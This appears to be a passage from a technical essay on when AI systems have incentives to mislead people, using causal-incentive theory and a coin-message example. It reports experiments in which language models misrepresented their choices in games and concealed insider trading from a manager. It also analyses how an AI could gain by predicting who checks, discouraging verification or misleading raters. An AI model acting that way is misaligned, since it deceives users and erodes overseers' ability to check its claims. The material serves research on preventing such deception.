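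Deception in their sense can also occur without any information passing from sender to target. In their war game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The attacker prefers to attack only a weak defender, and attacks only if the defender retreats. The defender wants above all to avoid an attack, so it always stands firm. The arrow from strength to behaviour is therefore vacuous, and the attacker's probability that the defender is strong stays at 0.9. Yet a weak defender counts as deceiving the attacker, who acts as though the defender were strong.

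Whether this defender misleads anyone depends on the baseline. The signal changes nothing compared with silence, because an attacker who saw no signal would also hold back. But an honest retreat would have invited an attack, and compared with that, the signal preserves a false belief. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* raises the same question about a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey have adapted, the signal no longer favors a mate or a predator as the explanation, so it is unclear whether it is still deceptive. The war game suggests that it can be, since the definition does not require the signal to change anyone's probabilities.

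Ward and colleagues (2022) call a sender's rule truthful if the target, responding as well as possible, acts as though they had observed the fact directly. By that standard, an AI that consistently lies is truthful once the target knows its rule, because the target can reverse every message and so is not deceived. Sobel writes that deception is possible only if the receiver is "open to influence", and here the messages can influence the target only towards the truth.

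### A message that arrives too late to matter

If an AI misleads to influence someone, it should mislead less when it cannot influence them. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested this with 18 language models. In the main condition, a model chose A or B and sent the other player a message in its own words, and then the other player chose A or B. The model won 20 points if the choices matched, and the other player won 20 if they differed. In the prompt, Taylor and Bergen told the model to earn as many points as possible but did not mention lying.

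A model that had chosen A could therefore gain by claiming to have chosen B. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as a misrepresentation only if it clearly named the option that the model had not chosen. They ran each condition 144 times per model and compared the main condition with four others:

| Changed condition | Models that misrepresented significantly more in the main condition |
|---|---|
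| The other player chooses before the model does | 11 of 18 |
| Every outcome is worth 0 points | 11 of 18 |
| The players can both get their best result by cooperating | 4 of 18 |
| The prompt adds that lying is morally wrong | 8 of 18 |

When the other player has already chosen, the message comes too late to affect that choice, so there is no arrow from the message to the choice. Whether the other player had already chosen changed what many models sent. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since 18 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive if timing made no difference.

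The cooperative game is harder to interpret. Taylor and Bergen's results list four models with a significant difference, but their discussion mentions only one. They found 244 cases where a model announced the cooperative option and chose the safe one, and 66 where it did the reverse. Even in this game, a model that doubts its partner may gain from misrepresenting its choice.

The highest rate of misrepresentation in the main condition was roughly 50%. If a model named an option every time and misrepresented its choice half the time, whichever option it chose, its messages would be independent of its choices. The most deceptive models may therefore have been closer to the fixed regime, in which messages contain no information, than to the lying one. Taylor and Bergen would also expect 50% from an ideally rational player facing another such player, but say this interpretation needs much stronger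 evidence.

Nobody received the messages, so the experiment measured what the models sent, not whether the messages would have misled anyone. The prompt supplied the selfish goal, and the models may have been imitating strategies from texts about similar games. A follow-up with one model, Llama 3 70B, found significantly less misrepresentation when the prompt stated that the other player could also see the points, so small changes in the description can affect the results. The experiment tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

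Fewer misrepresentations also need not mean more true messages, because a model could avoid naming either option. A late message gives a selfish player no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, so the drop suggests that many models lean towards accuracy when nothing is at stake. An account based on self-interest alone would not predict this.

### A manager who already knows

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that a deceptive-looking message is weak evidence of a deceptive process. If a system tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it, it will trade and hide the fact a quarter of the time, even though its report is independent of its action.

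Language models add a similar element of chance, because they usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution. In one of Shkolnikov's tests, when the sampling method left the false answer available, about a fifth of the sampled answers were false, and some of these came from models that had ranked the true answer higher. The main measure was therefore the probability a model gave to the concealing answer, divided by the combined probability of the concealing and truthful answers.

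The tests ran two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in a reconstruction of an earlier experiment about insider trading. Each model played Alpha, a trading system that had bought shares after a confidential tip about a merger. A manager, Amy, then asked whether Alpha had received non-public information. In one version Amy knew nothing about the source of the trade, and in the other she already knew about the tip. Concealing the tip did not change the trade's profits in this comparison.

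Amy's ignorance of the tip raised the preference for concealment by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. As with the late message, the models were more inclined to mislead when the recipient could be misled. The effect was much larger with positively framed questions (59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen) than with negatively framed ones (8 and 1). A follow-up tested whether the models were responding to what Amy might come to believe, but the results were inconclusive.

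Shkolnikov also varied the persona and the payoff. Telling Alpha to maximise returns should increase concealment when it protects the profits and reduce it when it forfeits them. These were the changes with positively framed questions:

| Model | Concealment protects the profits | Concealment forfeits the profits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +12 points | +3 points |
| Qwen | +9 points | +4 points |

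The persona increased concealment even when concealment worked against the persona's stated goal. This is only weak evidence against the simple explanation that the models were pursuing Alpha's profits, because in these conditions the models too often failed checks of whether they understood the payoff. Shkolnikov therefore treats the comparison as exploratory.

Another test compared two prompts. Both included an instruction to protect the profits and a rule that disclosure would forfeit them, and one added an explicit strategy of hiding the source. Adding the strategy raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. A goal that rewarded concealment was therefore far from equivalent to an instruction to conceal. The test was not preregistered, and it cannot show where any remaining tendency to conceal came from, since the models could have learned it in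 training.

The design also doesn't determine which regime applies. Alpha received the tip in every version of the scenario, so the truthful answer was always to admit it. A system that denied inside knowledge whatever had happened would give the same answers as one that denied it only when the denial was false. The arrow from fact to message is vacuous in the first system but not in the second. Telling them apart would require otherwise identical runs in which no tip arrived.

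## Does dividing the arrow remove the incentive to mislead?

Suppose the AI in the running example earns one point whenever the human believes the coin shows 1, and nothing otherwise. The human still looks the coin up with probability 0.3, whatever the message. For a fair coin, sending message 1 earns the AI 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 points on average, and sending message 0 earns it 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. The AI does best by always saying 1, which misleads the human whenever the coin shows 0.

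The difference of 0.56 comes entirely from people who do not look. A designer who cannot stop false messages from working when people do not look might at least stop rewarding their effects.

### What counts as an incentive to influence a belief

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, describe a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants good test results. To determine whether the lecturer has an incentive to influence attendance, they ask what the test results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. If the expected results would change, attendance is a means by which the decision affects the lecturer's goal. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to influence illness because the decision cannot affect it.

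Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. Let Y be the reward and o what the agent observes before deciding. The agent has such an incentive on a variable X if, for some observation o and some alternative decision d,

E[Y(X_d) | o] ≠ E[Y | o]

under every optimal rule for making the decision. Y(X_d) is the reward if X took the value it would have had under d, while everything else responded to the agent's actual decision.

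If the AI sees that the coin shows 0, its best message is 1, which earns 0.63 points on average. If the human's belief were instead the one message 0 would have produced, the AI would earn 0.07. Because these payoffs differ, the AI has an instrumental control incentive on the belief.

Everitt and colleagues also prove a criterion that needs only the graph. A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to the reward. "Admits" means that at least one model with that graph has the incentive. The incentive is therefore impossible without such a path, but when the path exists, whether a particular model has the incentive depends on its structural functions.

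The criterion doesn't distinguish honest influence from dishonest influence either. If the AI earned its point for true beliefs instead of for belief in 1, a true message would earn 0.93 and a false one 0.37. This AI would also have an incentive to influence the belief, and would do so by telling the truth. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, finds the same ambiguity in its own diagrams, where an honest route and a manipulative route run through the same variable. The criterion therefore indicates an incentive whether the system earns its overseer's trust or manipulates the overseer.

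### Two arrows that are never live together

Suppose the designer now rewards the AI only for the beliefs of people who have looked. The AI earns a point if C = 1 and B = 1, which adds an arrow from the gate C to the reward Y.

| Context | Arrow M → B | Arrow B → Y | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not checked (C = 0) | Live | Vacuous | 0 |
| Checked (C = 1) | Vacuous | Live | 1 if the coin shows 1, otherwise 0 |

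Either message now earns an average of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 points. The graph still contains the path M → B → Y, so it admits an incentive under the criterion, but this model doesn't have one because a change in the message can't reach the reward in any context. The relay described earlier works the same way, since its switch connects only one side at a time.

Example 2 in *Causal Effect Identification with Context-specific Independence Relations of Control Variables* has this structure. A route from X to Y runs through Z and then W (not the coin here), and a two-valued control variable T has no causes of its own. The arrow Z → W is vacuous when T = 0, and W → Y is vacuous when T = 1. The graph alone does not identify the effect of X on Y, but the labels show that there is none:

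1. When T = 0, the route breaks between Z and W, so P(y | do(x), T = 0) = P(y | T = 0).
2. When T = 1, it breaks between W and Y, so P(y | do(x), T = 1) = P(y | T = 1).
3. Setting X does not change T, so averaging over the two values of T gives P(y | do(x)) = P(y).

Suppose X is an AI's message, Z the human's belief, W the human's decision and Y the AI's reward. The message can mislead the human in both contexts because the arrow from X to Z is always active, but the AI never gains from misleading the human.

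The same reasoning extends the graphical criterion to labelled graphs, although Everitt and colleagues do not state this extension. Each context has its own graph, obtained by deleting the arrows that are vacuous in that context. If none of these graphs has a directed path from the decision through X to the reward, then Y(X_d) equals Y in every context, so their averages are also equal. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on X. The argument requires that the decision not affect the gate and that the deleted arrows be vacuous in the functional sense, meaning that no individual's response would change.

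Everitt and colleagues note that causal diagrams struggle to express, among other things, causal relationships that change over time. Labels help when a recorded variable governs the change, but the separation has to be exact. Suppose the designer's records wrongly list 5% of the people who did not look as having looked. Message 1 then earns 0.05 × 0.56 = 0.028 points more than message 0. This difference is small, but an AI with nothing else to gain would still send message 1 every time.

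### Leaving a path out of the objective

Path-specific objectives remove an incentive by changing what the agent optimises, even if the path remains in the environment. Farquhar and colleagues designed them for what they call delicate state, a part of the environment for which a good reward is hard to specify and where an agent's deliberate interference can easily do harm. Their examples include a person's political beliefs, which a designer may have no right to rank from better to worse.

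The objective scores each action by the reward it would produce if the delicate state developed as it would have after a default action, while the rest of the environment responded to the action being scored. The agent maximises Y(a, Z_ā), where Y is the reward, a the action, ā the default action and Z the delicate state. Changing Z can no longer increase the reward, so the agent has no incentive to control Z.

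Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path beside a river. The agent has three options:

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1 | Reward 1 |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10 |
| Barge | The person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

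An ordinary agent barges, takes the short path and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it assigns a value of 0 to barging and then taking the short path. It takes the long path instead and earns 1. If the designer could have written down a penalty of 11 for barging, the same behavior would have earned the ordinary agent −1 and the path-specific agent 1.

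The path-specific agent does respond to the person's actual position. If it sometimes acts at random and accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short path. A sender with a path-specific objective might similarly exploit a false belief the human already held, though it would have no reason to create one.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting the default by simulating a trustworthy policy, assuming a rule for how the delicate state normally develops, or holding the state at its current value. With any of these methods, the assumed state must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive returns. Everitt and colleagues' remedy for the recommender system uses the last method. They would reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, so that changing the user's opinions would not raise its score.

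### Removing an incentive without removing the influence

An agent without an incentive to change something may still change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need a third property, stability, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate state are unlikely to damage it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people are already exposed to influences from many sources. They also say that stability is hard to prove and a matter of degree.

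Their simulation of a recommender system lacks this property. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

Stability matters at least as much for messages. The AI that earns points only from people who have looked earns 0.15 whatever it says, so it has no reason to lie. But 70% of people do not look and will usually believe it. Its messages to them depend on something other than this reward, perhaps habits from earlier training or a slight preference for shorter messages. Taylor and Bergen's results for games with nothing at stake are mildly encouraging, but an indifferent AI can still mislead people by accident.

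The objective is also difficult to compute. According to Farquhar and colleagues, experiments do not identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. The obstacle is a variable that the action affects and that in turn affects the reward along both a permitted path and an excluded one. This variable would have to take two values at once, as trust would in the earlier discussion of mediation. A simulator avoids this problem because it can rerun the same random events with a different action. Outside a simulator, the designer needs a way to observe beliefs and assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

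### Excluding the path through people who do not look

With a single message and a gate that it cannot affect, the calculation is easy. The multiplexer divided the human's belief into the belief if unchecked and the belief if checked. Let the designer treat the belief if unchecked as delicate, with message 0 as the default. The table compares the AI's expected reward under this objective with the alternatives:

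| What the AI earns a point for | Coin 0, message 0 | Coin 0, message 1 | Coin 1, message 0 | Coin 1, message 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any belief in 1 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Belief in 1, leaving out the path through the belief if unchecked | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Belief in 1 among people who have looked | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Any true belief | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

In the second and third rows, the message does not affect the reward. The two objectives differ only by 0.07 points, the share of people who would not look and would believe 1 after the default message. Both remove the incentive to say 1 when the coin shows 0, and also when it shows 1.

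A different default wouldn't help. If the default were the honest message, the second row would read 0.07, 0.07, 0.93 and 0.93. The amounts for coin 1 would be higher, but the AI would still earn the same for the truth as for a lie, because a path-specific objective selects arrows, and a true message of 1 travels along the same arrows as a false one.

The agent in the ice cream example could still get some reward from the long path, which didn't involve the person's position. The recommender can still get clicks by matching posts to the opinions a user already has. In both cases the designer wants the system to leave the delicate state alone. But an informative message is only useful if it changes a belief, so an objective that ignores every change in belief gives no reward for informing someone.

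The designer could try a finer division, treating some of a person's beliefs as delicate and others as safe to influence. This might work for two unrelated subjects, but it fails if the beliefs affect one another, as they usually do. Someone who learns that the AI was right about the coin may trust it more on politics, and someone whose politics have changed may trust different sources on other subjects. The AI can also still mislead people about the safe subjects, because the division is only by subject.

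### Paying for the message instead of the belief

Only the last row of the table rewards honesty, and it requires someone to know how the coin landed. The people who look know how it landed, but rewarding the AI when their beliefs are true would not encourage honesty, because they believe the truth whatever the AI says. The designer can instead compare what these people found with what the AI said.

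Suppose the AI earns a point for any belief in 1 and loses k points whenever a person who looks finds that its message was false. This adds a direct arrow from the message to the reward, live only in the checked context. If the coin shows 0, the two messages earn:

- message 0 (true): 0.07
- message 1 (false): 0.63 − 0.3k

The AI does better by sending the true message if k is greater than 0.56 / 0.3, or about 1.87. If the coin shows 1, this is true for any penalty. The gate separates the incentives here, even though it does not separate the two kinds of influence. False messages would be just as effective as before at misleading people who do not look, but the AI would have no reason to send them.

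The separation depends on the AI not knowing who will look. A variable has value of information, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, if the agent could get more reward by observing it before deciding. Without the penalty, observing the gate has no value to the AI, because message 1 is at least as good in both contexts. With a penalty of 2, an AI that could observe the gate would tell the truth to everyone who looks and say 1 to everyone else. When the coin shows 0, its expected reward would rise from 0.07 to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The penalty therefore makes the AI honest when it cannot predict checks, but also gives it an incentive to predict them.

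Partial prediction has a milder effect. If the AI thinks a particular person will look with probability p, a false 1 gains it 0.8 × (1 − p) points in expected belief and costs it p × k in expected penalties. The truth therefore pays better only if

k > 0.8 × (1 − p) / p.

For p = 0.3 this gives 1.87 again, and for p = 0.05 it gives 15.2. The designer must base the penalty on the person who seems least likely to look, not on the average person. If the AI is certain that someone will not look, no penalty is large enough.

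### When the message can move the gate

The AI would also benefit from choosing the gate's value. If nobody ever looked, always saying 1 would earn it 0.9 points instead of 0.78. Everitt and colleagues call this value of control and distinguish it from an instrumental control incentive, which requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable. Carey and colleagues point out that without that requirement, a chess program would have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. As long as no path leads from the message to the gate, the AI cannot act on its interest in the gate's value.

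Telling the human that there is no need to check opens such a path. With the figures from the earlier example, adding this reassurance to message 1 raises the AI's expected reward from 0.63 to 0.81 when the coin shows 0, but lowers it from 0.93 to 0.91 when the coin shows 1. An AI that knows the coin and earns points for belief in 1 therefore gains from discouraging checks only when its claim is false. A human who understood this could treat the reassurance as a warning sign, and the reassurance would stop working.

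A path-specific objective can help with this part of the problem, because a designer may want a human's decision to check left alone. Treating the gate as delicate means calculating the reward as if each person looked whenever they would have looked without the reassurance. The reassurance then adds nothing to the reward. The false claim still earns 0.56 points more than the true one, so this objective protects checking but does not make the AI honest. The designer also faces the cross-world problem again if the only data come from the original messages.

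If the message can change the gate, the rule about arrows that are never live together also needs revising. An AI that earns points only when C = 1 and the coin shows 1 has no reason to influence beliefs, but it has a reason to get people to look, which is harmless in this case. If it instead earned points when people who have not looked believe the coin shows 1, it would gain from keeping them from looking.

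Some agents learn to seek out contexts in which they have influence. *CAIMAN* (2025), a robotics paper, treats the arrows from a robot's actions to the objects around it as active or inactive depending on the situation. For example, a robot must be close to a box to push it. The training method rewards the robot for reaching states in which it can influence objects, which makes learning more efficient. A sender rewarded in the same way for influencing people would have a reason to find or create contexts in which they do not check its messages.

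The graph doesn't show whether a particular system can use a manipulation channel. *The Veto Variable* makes this point about its own diagrams, in which the channel is an assumption. Path-specific analysis can classify the channel, but we need other evidence to establish that it is available to the system and worth using.

### Rewards under sound verification

The gate in these examples is a human choice that the AI might predict or change. With sound verification, the gate is instead whether the claim is true, and nothing the AI writes can change whether, for example, 8,053 is prime.

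Suppose the AI earns a point whenever the human accepts its claim, and the human rejects any claim that fails the check or comes without support. Let the check accept a false claim with probability at most 0.01 and a true claim with good support with probability at least 0.9. The AI's expected reward is then:

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Valid support | At least 0.9 | None exists |
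| Any other argument | Depends on the check | At most 0.01 |
| No support | 0 | 0 |

A path-specific objective is unnecessary because the ordinary reward for acceptance already gives the AI at least 0.9 points for properly supporting a true claim and almost nothing for arguing for a false one. The graph still has the path from message to acceptance to reward, so there is still an incentive by Everitt and colleagues' criterion. With perfect soundness, that incentive would exist only in the context where the claim is true.

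This depends on people rejecting unsupported claims by default, so that an AI gains nothing by talking them out of checking. If people accepted half of all unsupported claims, an AI with a false claim would do best to avoid the check, just as the AI in the coin example gains when people do not look.

A small positive reward for false claims can still add up. An AI that could submit the same false claim 100 times, with independent checks, might get it accepted at least once with probability as high as 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The bound of 0.01 should therefore apply to the whole series of attempts. A small penalty for each rejection also works. If a rejected claim loses 0.02 points, a false claim earns at most 0.01 − 0.99 × 0.02 points on average, which is slightly below zero, so an AI that can stay silent without penalty has no reason to make one. A well-supported true claim still earns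 at least 0.898 points on average.

The AI still has an incentive to choose which true claims to make. It earns as much for reporting only the three successful runs of a faulty program as for reporting the full record, and possibly more if the full record leads people to reject its next claim. These figures also don't apply to people whose error rate has no proven bound, such as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

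### Beliefs that outlast the message

These calculations assume that the AI sends one message and receives one reward. But training often involves the same people repeatedly, and their beliefs can persist between rounds. A rater might believe a false claim on Monday, when no reward depends on it, and then score the same model's answers on Tuesday. The two arrows are never active at the same time, but the rater's memory connects them. If the false claim makes Tuesday's answers look better, the model will earn a higher score.

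One remedy is to use the rater's later feedback only to train a new model, not the one that influenced them. This keeps the arrow from the old model's messages to the rater's beliefs but removes the arrow from those beliefs to the old model's reward. It does over time what the gate C did between groups of people, and nobody has to decide which beliefs are delicate. However, each model has to finish its work before anyone uses the feedback, which rules out training methods in which the AI adapts to the human's answers during a task.

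If the old model convinced a rater that a faulty method works, the rater will still reward the new model for using it. For the incentive to mislead to disappear, the old model also has to be indifferent to what the new one learns, because a model that wanted its successor to share its aims would still have a reason to influence the rater.

*MONA* (2025) breaks the connection within a single model. MONA is a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate results, which include an overseer's approval based on how useful the action is likely to be later. The paper uses the criterion from Everitt and colleagues to prove that a MONA agent has a control incentive on the next state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on all of them.

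For the rater, this means that the model can no longer gain from a false claim on Monday through its effect on Tuesday's scores. But if the overseer reads Monday's message before approving it and has no other source of information, the overseer's belief lies on the path from the message to the approval. The model can then still gain by misleading the overseer on Monday.
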